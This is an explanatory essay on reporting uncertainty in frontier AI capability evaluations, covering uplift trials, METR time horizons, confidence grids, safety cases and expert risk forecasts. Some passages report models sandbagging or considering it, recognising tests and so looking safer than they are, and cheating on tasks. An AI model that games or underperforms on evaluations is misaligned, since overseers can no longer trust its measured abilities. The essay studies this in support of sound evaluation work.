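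Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main outcome does. But the researchers added it after the fact, and it concerns a typical single task, not the whole sequence. (It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62.)

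The paper concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is too strong, because the main result can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate. A safer summary would be: "Four of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI and five of 76 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and a later analysis of all the tasks suggests a modest benefit."

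Written biology tests gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. Most readers will take "4.16 times" to refer to accuracy, so a report should give the two percentages alongside any ratio.

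### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show how wide an interval can become when a test has too few hard tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long each task takes a human expert and runs the AI model on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads the 50% time horizon from that curve.

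| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

In a January note, METR (2026) gave the figures for Opus 4.5, warned readers to take the error bars seriously, and said it had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for Opus 4.6 and explains that the interval is so wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and there were few long ones to show where it would start to fail.

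Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. Later in January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the intervals for recent models became significantly narrower. But models soon became too capable for the larger set, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

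Even these wide intervals omit some sources of uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact, widens the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

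The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 comes from extending the curve beyond the data, since none of METR's tasks at the time took longer than 30 hours. A report could more safely say that the time horizon is "probably at least 5 hours, and the test can't set a useful upper limit".

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may differ in capability even though their intervals overlap. Both attempted many of the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and putting an interval around the average difference, which removes much of the shared error. A developer comparing a new model with one it already considers safe should do the same.

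### When the interval includes the threshold

To compare a result with a threshold, a team has to express both in the same unit. In the invented trial, the warning sign is a doubling, which is a risk ratio of 2.

| 95% interval for the ratio | What the developer can report |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.6 | The trial excludes a doubling |
| 2.4 to 5.1 | The trial shows more than a doubling |
| 0.5 to 3.9 (the actual result) | The trial neither shows nor excludes a doubling |

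In the third case, reporting only that 1.4 is below 2 would be misleading. A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the true value is above or below a threshold, so it would also be misleading to say that the model has "about an even chance" of being over the threshold because 2 is near the middle of the interval.

The developer should set a rule for acting on the interval before the results arrive. A precautionary rule requires stronger safeguards unless the whole interval is below the threshold, while the opposite rule requires them only if the whole interval is above it. A small trial gives a wide interval, which leads to stronger safeguards under the precautionary rule but lets the developer avoid them under the opposite one. This is a good argument for the precautionary rule, since it gives developers a reason to run larger trials.

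Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much can depend on the uncertainty in a measured result. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy sets two conditions for meeting the threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to be. AI must also plausibly be the cause. In September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, but by early November it had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

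METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

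The interval alone doesn't establish that, since its lower end, 1.3 times, is well short of a doubling. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend from the wording of the policy, under which expected progress counts and a plausible link to AI is enough. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could still make its position clear by writing: "Progress is about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Our threshold is a doubling, so this estimate doesn't show whether we have crossed it. Until we have better evidence, we will act as though we have crossed it."

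## Judge what the tests missed and assign a confidence level

A team can calculate sampling error, but not the effect of weak elicitation or a badly chosen task. It has to judge how serious such problems are and express the remaining doubt as a confidence level.

### Doubts that no interval covers

| Source of doubt | Usual effect on the measured ability | Evidence that would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
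| Weak elicitation | Too low | Scores that stop rising as testers add time, tools and expertise |
| Proxy task unlike the real one | Too low or too high | A trial closer to the real task |
| Saturated test | Can't separate strong models | Harder tasks |
| Leaked test | Too high | Unpublished tasks |
| Model recognises the test | Too low or too high, and often makes behaviour look safer | More realistic tests, and checks of the model's internal activity |
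| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Audits of transcripts, and extra training on the task to see whether scores jump |
| Tools that appear after release | Too low for later use | Repeat tests when better tools appear |

Two biology results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 show how much elicitation and test software can affect scores. In one test, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Anthropic then gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight attempts by an earlier model, and it did better on every measure. When Anthropic updated the software for another test, a set of virology questions with images, to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56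 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

Proxy tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a study of AI help with real weapons might break national security laws or treaties, so researchers substitute harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria. These may be easier than the dangerous procedure, or leave out the step that defeats most attackers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn of the opposite error in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where a developer that hopes to show its model is safe picks a needlessly hard task.

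Marking can also introduce errors. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Its automatic marking may reject designs that would work and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus.

Barrett and colleagues judge evidence by how much it changes the probability of a claim. Passing a saturated test changes it little. Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold would pass a test 98% of the time, and a model that hasn't would pass it 90% of the time. A team that thinks its model is 50% likely to have crossed the threshold should raise that to only 52% after a pass, but lower it to 17% after a failure. The test can still help to clear a weak model, but it is nearly useless for identifying a dangerous one. The virology questions may be nearing saturation, since experts averaged 0.22 on them and Mythos 5.1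 scored 0.58.

If a model's training data included a test's answers, the score will overstate the model's skill. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, notes that testers increasingly keep their data private for this reason. Anthropic's RNA test used sequences that its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had never published.

The hardest doubts to remove are about models that recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce reasoning text from OpenAI's o3 that raised the possibility of doing badly on purpose to be deployed. Testers can search for such passages, but finding none proves little. Anthropic studied an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that converts a model's internal activity into words. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the tool's output repeatedly described a graded exercise, although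 the conversation never mentioned grading.

Anthropic also checked whether the model had deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). It sampled 500 transcripts from tests of whether the model could help with known biological weapons and 300 from cyber tests, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is reassuring about those tests, but the sample didn't include the tests for novel weapons, and a model that hid its ability well would leave little trace in a transcript.

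Finally, a result can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outsiders added scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools) to some models and got stronger cyber performance than pre-release tests had found. A finding that a model failed at something should therefore include the date and the tools used.

Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is, so a failure is usually weaker evidence of what it can do than a success. If a model completes a new and realistic task, it has the skill, whatever else was wrong with the test.

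Under Dethier's rule, an error with a known direction should change the finding, for example from "10%" to "at least 10%". Only errors whose direction is unknown should lower the confidence level.

### An evidence and agreement grid for AI

The IPCC's evidence ratings need only small changes to suit AI findings. "Limited" could mean a single kind of test, or several that share a serious weakness. "Medium" could mean several kinds of test with important gaps, and "robust" could mean several independent kinds that support the same conclusion, including at least one close to the real task. Independence matters because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. A second set of questions from the same writers rarely meets that standard.

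Agreement is harder to adapt because IPCC authors survey a literature that any specialist can read, whereas an AI developer may hold all the evidence about its model. Its staff might agree unanimously, but they share data and an employer, and many want to release the model. Outsiders who have read only the published summary can confirm that the conclusion follows from it, but not that the summary is fair. If no outsider has reviewed the work at all, the lack of dissent is not evidence of agreement.

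It seems better to keep the agreement axis, but count only assessors outside the company and take account of how much they saw. Rating only the evidence would also avoid the problem, but it wouldn't show when specialists read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions. The version below makes these changes and adds a row for findings that no outsider has assessed.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
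|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement:** outside assessors saw the full evidence and agree | Low or medium confidence | Medium or high | High or very high |
| **Medium agreement:** most agree, or all agree after seeing only part of the evidence | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low agreement:** outside assessors disagree about the conclusion | The two terms only | Low | Medium |
| **Untested:** no outsider has assessed the finding | The two terms only | The two terms only | Medium at most |

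These levels are starting points, not a formula. As before, "the two terms" means only the evidence and agreement ratings. An outside review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, can move a finding out of the bottom row.

A published rating should reflect how far readers can rely on the finding, and they can't rely on evidence that nobody independent has seen. A developer might object that limiting the rating for this reason penalises it for evidence it can't safely share. Its staff may well have good reason to be more confident than the grid allows, and they can use that private judgement when they decide on safeguards.

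### The biological judgement on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short, and added that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". The main tests were these:

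| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside and internal experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4 | The biologists' median was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert |
| Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent | Graders found the plans only marginally feasible |
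| Five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of generalists, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart |
| The model predicted the properties of RNA sequences and designed new ones | It beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on design and the 90th on prediction |
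| The model predicted which altered virus shells would assemble | It beat a standard protein-modelling program |

The model reached Anthropic's thresholds for notable capability on both automated tests (the last two rows). Anthropic treats such tests as necessary but not sufficient, which is reasonable because designing a sequence is only one step towards a weapon. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on weaknesses people saw when working with the model. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design. It also made order-of-magnitude errors in scaling, misreported some findings from real papers, and gave overly optimistic plans until a user challenged it.

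These weaknesses are good evidence against CB-2 because only an expert would catch the mistakes, so a team using the model would still need an expert to check its work.

The crop disease exercise is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. It tested whether generalists with a model could match specialists, and they nearly did. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Anthropic accepted the organisers' view that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The exercise doesn't show that the model crosses the threshold, because protecting a crop differs from building a weapon and a plant disease specialist may not be a world-leading expert. But of all the tests, it most directly compared people who had scarce expertise with people who didn't.

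Anthropic also disclosed that the red-teamers generally used an earlier version of the model, without refusal training, rather than the one it released. It suspects that the earlier version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, and wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence. The mismatch probably led the tests to understate the released model's ability.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold, but had three main criticisms. They objected that the judgement relied on few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They suspected weak elicitation in the RNA test, where they estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They also wanted a third party to check the biological judgement using Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

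The complaint about the small number of experts is the strongest. Three chemistry experts' assessments ranged from "no useful information" to the level of a knowledgeable specialist, so a fourth could easily change the overall conclusion. The comparison of resources is less convincing, because a model may need less money than a person to do the same work. Anthropic's longer run of the same test is better evidence of weak elicitation, although the reports on earlier attempts may have helped as much as the extra time did.

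The grid gives medium confidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The evidence is medium because Anthropic used several kinds of test, but the groups were small and the crop disease exercise counts against the conclusion. Agreement is also medium because the outside reviewers accepted the conclusion but saw only the public evidence. A stricter assessor could call the evidence limited and the confidence low. Anthropic could raise the rating by recruiting more experts, having them test the released model, and letting an outside group assess the unpublished results.

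Anthropic would have to publish the two ratings behind "medium confidence", and a critic could then dispute either one. This gives the label an advantage over "some uncertainty", though it may sound no more precise.

### Two expert bodies without a scale

Groups that review the whole field are in a position more like the IPCC's. Two of them published major reports in 2026. Bengio and colleagues published theirs in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts, and the 40-member UN panel (United Nations, 2026) released a preliminary report in July. Neither report sets out a confidence or likelihood scale in its opening notes on scope and method, and neither attaches a rating to its main statements about biological misuse.

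Bengio and colleagues explain their doubts in ordinary sentences. They write that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk, and give their reasons. One recent trial found that models gave substantial help with proxy tasks. Earlier trials found small effects or none, but they had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. In another study, a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but some specialists think that equipment, materials and practical difficulty would still stop most novices. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

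A careful reader could fill in the grid from this account, but would have to work through several pages to do it. There is fairly strong evidence that models match experts on tests of relevant knowledge, but limited evidence and low agreement about how this affects real-world risk. The same chapter also uses "likely" and "probably" without defining either word numerically.

The UN panel is much less specific. It warns that advanced abilities "may allow novice private actors" to misuse AI in several fields, including biotechnology. It also mentions "potential assistance" with biological threats, in a passage mostly about cyberattacks. "May" could mean that the evidence is limited, that the outcome is unlikely, or both.

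Neither group shows how far its members agree on this point. The UN panel declares a broad consensus on its report as a whole but says it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Bengio's writing team had full discretion over its text, and the government-nominated advisers provided only technical feedback, so their names on the contributors' page don't show that they accepted each finding.

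The two reports also aren't independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers on the first.

The UN panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, so it has time to adopt a scale. It could ask each member to rate the main findings privately before discussing them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to do, and then publish the spread of answers. With 40 members, that would give a better measure of agreement than a general statement of consensus.

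### GRADE and its list of faults

Groups that write medical guidelines often use GRADE, the method that an IPCC steering committee described as a complement to the 2010 note. Assessors rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Assessors then lower the rating by one level for a serious fault, or by two for a very serious one, in any of five areas:

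- risk of bias, such as a trial whose assessors knew which treatment each patient had received
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, where the people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question
- imprecision, usually because a study was small
- publication bias, where researchers leave unwelcome results unpublished

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large. They give a reason for each change, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole judgement.

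Under GRADE, the 153-person laboratory trial might provide only very low certainty evidence about whether today's models help novices build a virus, even though the researchers ran it well. The trial was randomised, so its rating starts at high. Its interval was wide enough to justify lowering the rating by two levels for imprecision. The rating drops another level for indirectness because the participants did harmless tasks with models that are now more than a year old.

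The five faults cover most of the problems with AI tests. Sandbagging is a risk of bias, a proxy task is indirect, and a developer that withholds results can cause publication bias. To explain the "medium" on the evidence axis of the Mythos 5.1 judgement, an assessor could list the use of an unreleased version, the chemistry experts' conflicting scores, the choice of a crop disease and the small number of experts.

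GRADE's starting levels suit AI less well. Red-teaming has no control group, so it would start at "low" at best. After one or two deductions, almost every dangerous capability finding would be "very low", and readers couldn't distinguish careful work from careless work. GRADE's final rating also doesn't record the direction of a fault. Weak elicitation and a leaked test would both lower the certainty, but weak elicitation suggests that a model is more capable than its score, while a leaked test suggests that it is less capable. An AI team could use GRADE's list of faults without its starting levels, and add the probable direction of each fault.

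### Numbers for each step of a safety argument

Engineers in some industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind. The team writing the case divides its main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. It then searches for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them, and records any it can't resolve. If the argument still holds, the team can assign a probability to each part and combine these probabilities.

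There are two standard ways to combine the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- The product method multiplies them: P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
- The sum of doubts adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 1: P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

Barrett and colleagues tried the product method and the sum of doubts on a fragment of a cyber safety case. The fragment claimed that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five days, and shutting the model down within one more day. For illustration, they gave these steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also assigned probabilities to four linking assumptions. The product method gave the claim a probability of 20%. The sum of doubts gave a result below zero,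 which they rounded up to zero.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the claim, which would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of its seven parts. A full safety case is much larger, and with 50 parts, each would need about 99.9%. Nobody can reliably tell 99.3% from 99.9% when judging, say, whether staff will follow an emergency procedure under pressure.

Some of the pessimism also comes from the arithmetic. The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but the same staff and budget may support all three steps, so if one works the others probably will too. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does, but it gives only a lower bound on confidence. Thorough work can also score lower under both methods, since every extra step with any doubt attached lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let users correct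 for this by hand, which adds another subjective number.

The inputs are the more serious problem. A figure such as 60% for "monitoring will detect the attack within a day" is somebody's opinion, and multiplying it by six other opinions doesn't produce a measurement. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the estimates from a panel of language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong, and models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

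Bloomfield and Rushby are themselves cautious about the totals. They recommend using the totals to compare versions of an argument, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. Practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

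A simpler alternative is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which "7|9" means a team has identified nine reasons for doubt and resolved seven. This avoids invented probabilities, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A team could also improve its ratio by adding doubts that are easy to resolve.

Searching for doubts is worth adopting even if it doesn't produce a numerical confidence level. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the people who write a safety case search first for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it and then by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Under this method, Anthropic would have to list the crop disease exercise as a defeater of its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1,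 and either explain why it doesn't count or leave it on the list as unresolved.

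## Decide whether to give a probability of harm

A confidence level describes how good the evidence is, not how probable any harm is. A team that also wants to give a probability first has to decide what to estimate. It could estimate the probability that its model has a dangerous capability, that somebody uses the capability in an attack, or that the attack becomes a catastrophe. Test results help a lot in estimating the probability of the capability but much less in estimating that of an attack, and an estimate for catastrophe is mostly expert judgement.

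### From a capability to a catastrophe

Let C mean that the model has the capability, A that somebody uses it in a serious attack within a year, and H that the attack causes a catastrophe. The yearly probability of a catastrophe by this route is:

P(C) × P(A given C) × P(H given A and C)

Suppose a team estimates these at 50%, 2% and 5%. The result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The team knows the first number best because it has tested for the capability, but if more tests proved that the model has it, the result would only double. If the other two estimates could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 220, and further testing of the model would do little to narrow that range. (Tests that showed the model lacks the capability would be far more useful, since they would close this route altogether.)

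The formula includes attacks that the same people would have managed without the model. To report how much risk the model adds, the developer has to estimate that existing risk and subtract it.

| Step | Main basis | When a likelihood is justified |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Test results, uplift trials and red-teaming | When the tests resemble the real task and the team states what it believed beforehand |
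| Somebody attacks, given the capability | Incident records in cybersecurity, mostly expert judgement in biology | When the records cover similar attackers and targets, or after a formal survey of experts |
| The attack causes a catastrophe | Expert judgement and risk models | Only as a broad range, published with the experts' disagreement |

Even the probability that a model has the capability can't be calculated from a test result alone. In the example that applied Barrett and colleagues' approach to a saturated test, a failure lowered a team's estimate from 50% to 17%. The same failure would have lowered an estimate of 10% to about 2%, so readers need to know the starting estimate.

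*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel of cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, while a biology panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened. But the cyber records come from a time when people did most of the hacking, so they become less useful as AI does more of it.

Engineers estimate the probability of some disasters that have never happened. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a reactor. They held a workshop with 22 experts and concluded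 that the field has no agreed best method. This is awkward for developers, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

### The climate scale below 1%

In August 2024, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, proposed that the field adopt standard probability terms and use the IPCC's by default. The author thought that most public disagreement about AI came from honest confusion, and that the IPCC's terms had worked well for thirty years in a similarly controversial field. The proposal covered only cases where a writer would use words anyway, because the author preferred numbers in many other cases. The post also recommended putting the number in brackets after the term, as in "likely (75%)", so that readers don't have to look up what the term means.

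The author's main doubt was that AI researchers sometimes discuss probabilities more extreme than the scale can express. If "virtually certain" means 99–100%, the scale has no separate term for 99.99%. The author suggested that writers should probably use numbers in such cases.

Verbal probability terms are too imprecise for catastrophic harm. "Exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of 0–1%, so it covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. For a harm that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 at the first probability and one at the second. The risk could therefore rise or fall ten-thousandfold without the developer having to change the term in its report.

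Bands that each cover a factor of ten would show the difference.

| Probability in a year | Narrowest IPCC term | Expected deaths from a harm that would kill a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Very unlikely, or extremely unlikely below 5% | 100,000 to 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 10,000 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 1,000 to 100 |
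| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | 100 to 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | Exceptionally unlikely | 10 to 1 |
| Below 1 in a million | Exceptionally unlikely | Fewer than 1 |

Governments already plan for risks this small. A risk can qualify for Britain's National Security Risk Assessment if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

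Tenfold bands are crude, but experts who can't tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 3,000 may still have grounds for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Two recent surveys give some evidence on whether experts can make even that distinction for AI.

### What experts estimate for a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

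Safeguards made almost as much difference. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer's estimate should therefore state which safeguards it assumes, including those the developer doesn't control.

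Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025.

The institute also had a rare chance to check forecasts against a real uplift trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. They ran the survey before the results of the 153-person laboratory trial were known.

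| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Sampling error in the trial doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high. The Wilson interval for 4 successes among 77 people runs from about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was above it. The ranking of the groups is less certain, since the differences between them were not statistically significant.

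Forecasters in the surveys expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work. Readers therefore can't correct such forecasts by raising them all or lowering them all.

The 77 respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that range corresponds to between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths.

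When estimates vary this widely, the method of averaging matters as much as the estimates themselves. If half of a panel chose 1 in 100 and the other half chose 1 in 20,000, the ordinary average would be about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, would be about 1 in 1,400. A report that gives a panel's "average estimate" should name the method and publish the spread.

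The second 0.3% is also hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second survey. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about the result, but it is also possible that people don't accurately predict what they would believe if a condition were met. That would be a problem for a developer that plans to use conditional forecasts to set a threshold.

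After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues attribute the narrowing to better information, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, respondents would raise their estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The success rate would be five times higher with AI, but the estimated risk would only roughly double, which is a good reason not to report an uplift ratio as if it were an increase in risk.

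### Risk models for cyberattacks

A survey gives one number for the whole chain, while a risk model gives one for each link. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for the research group SaferAI, each for a different kind of attack. All nine use the same basic formula:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

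The chance of success depends in turn on a series of steps in the attack, each of which depends on the one before. The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without AI, using case studies and reports on past attacks. They then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They used a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first worked alone and gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a probability that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew values at random from each expert's ranges and calculated the damage, producing a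 distribution instead of a single figure.

This takes weeks or months even for one model, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. On the ransomware model, where the two methods could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts' overall estimate of how much AI raises the risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

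The human panel had problems too. Only nine of the 43 experts invited took part. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the starting value for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. In two of the nine models, AI that was then state of the art *reduced* the expected damage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very costly attacks from the calculation. The expected damage may therefore have fallen rather than risen partly because of how the estimates were collected.

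Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model is more useful for finding out where experts disagree. On ransomware, experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do than about whether each step of an attack would work. More capability tests wouldn't answer the questions about attackers and damage.

According to SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the ranges also leave out the possibility that the model has omitted a step or a whole type of attack, because an expert's interval covers only uncertainty within the model.

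When a team rates its evidence, consensus among simulated experts shouldn't count as agreement, because models trained on similar material can share mistakes. Developers will be tempted to use simulated experts in large numbers because they cost little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the median AI model put the risk at 10%, the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and newer models agreed even more closely. Human experts show no such convergence.

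### The UK yardstick and the American rule

Intelligence analysts have long had to report on rare events to busy officials, using evidence they often can't publish. Like the IPCC, British and American agencies use a fixed set of probability terms and rate confidence separately.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the UK scale, called the probability yardstick. The American scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the head of US intelligence.

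| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
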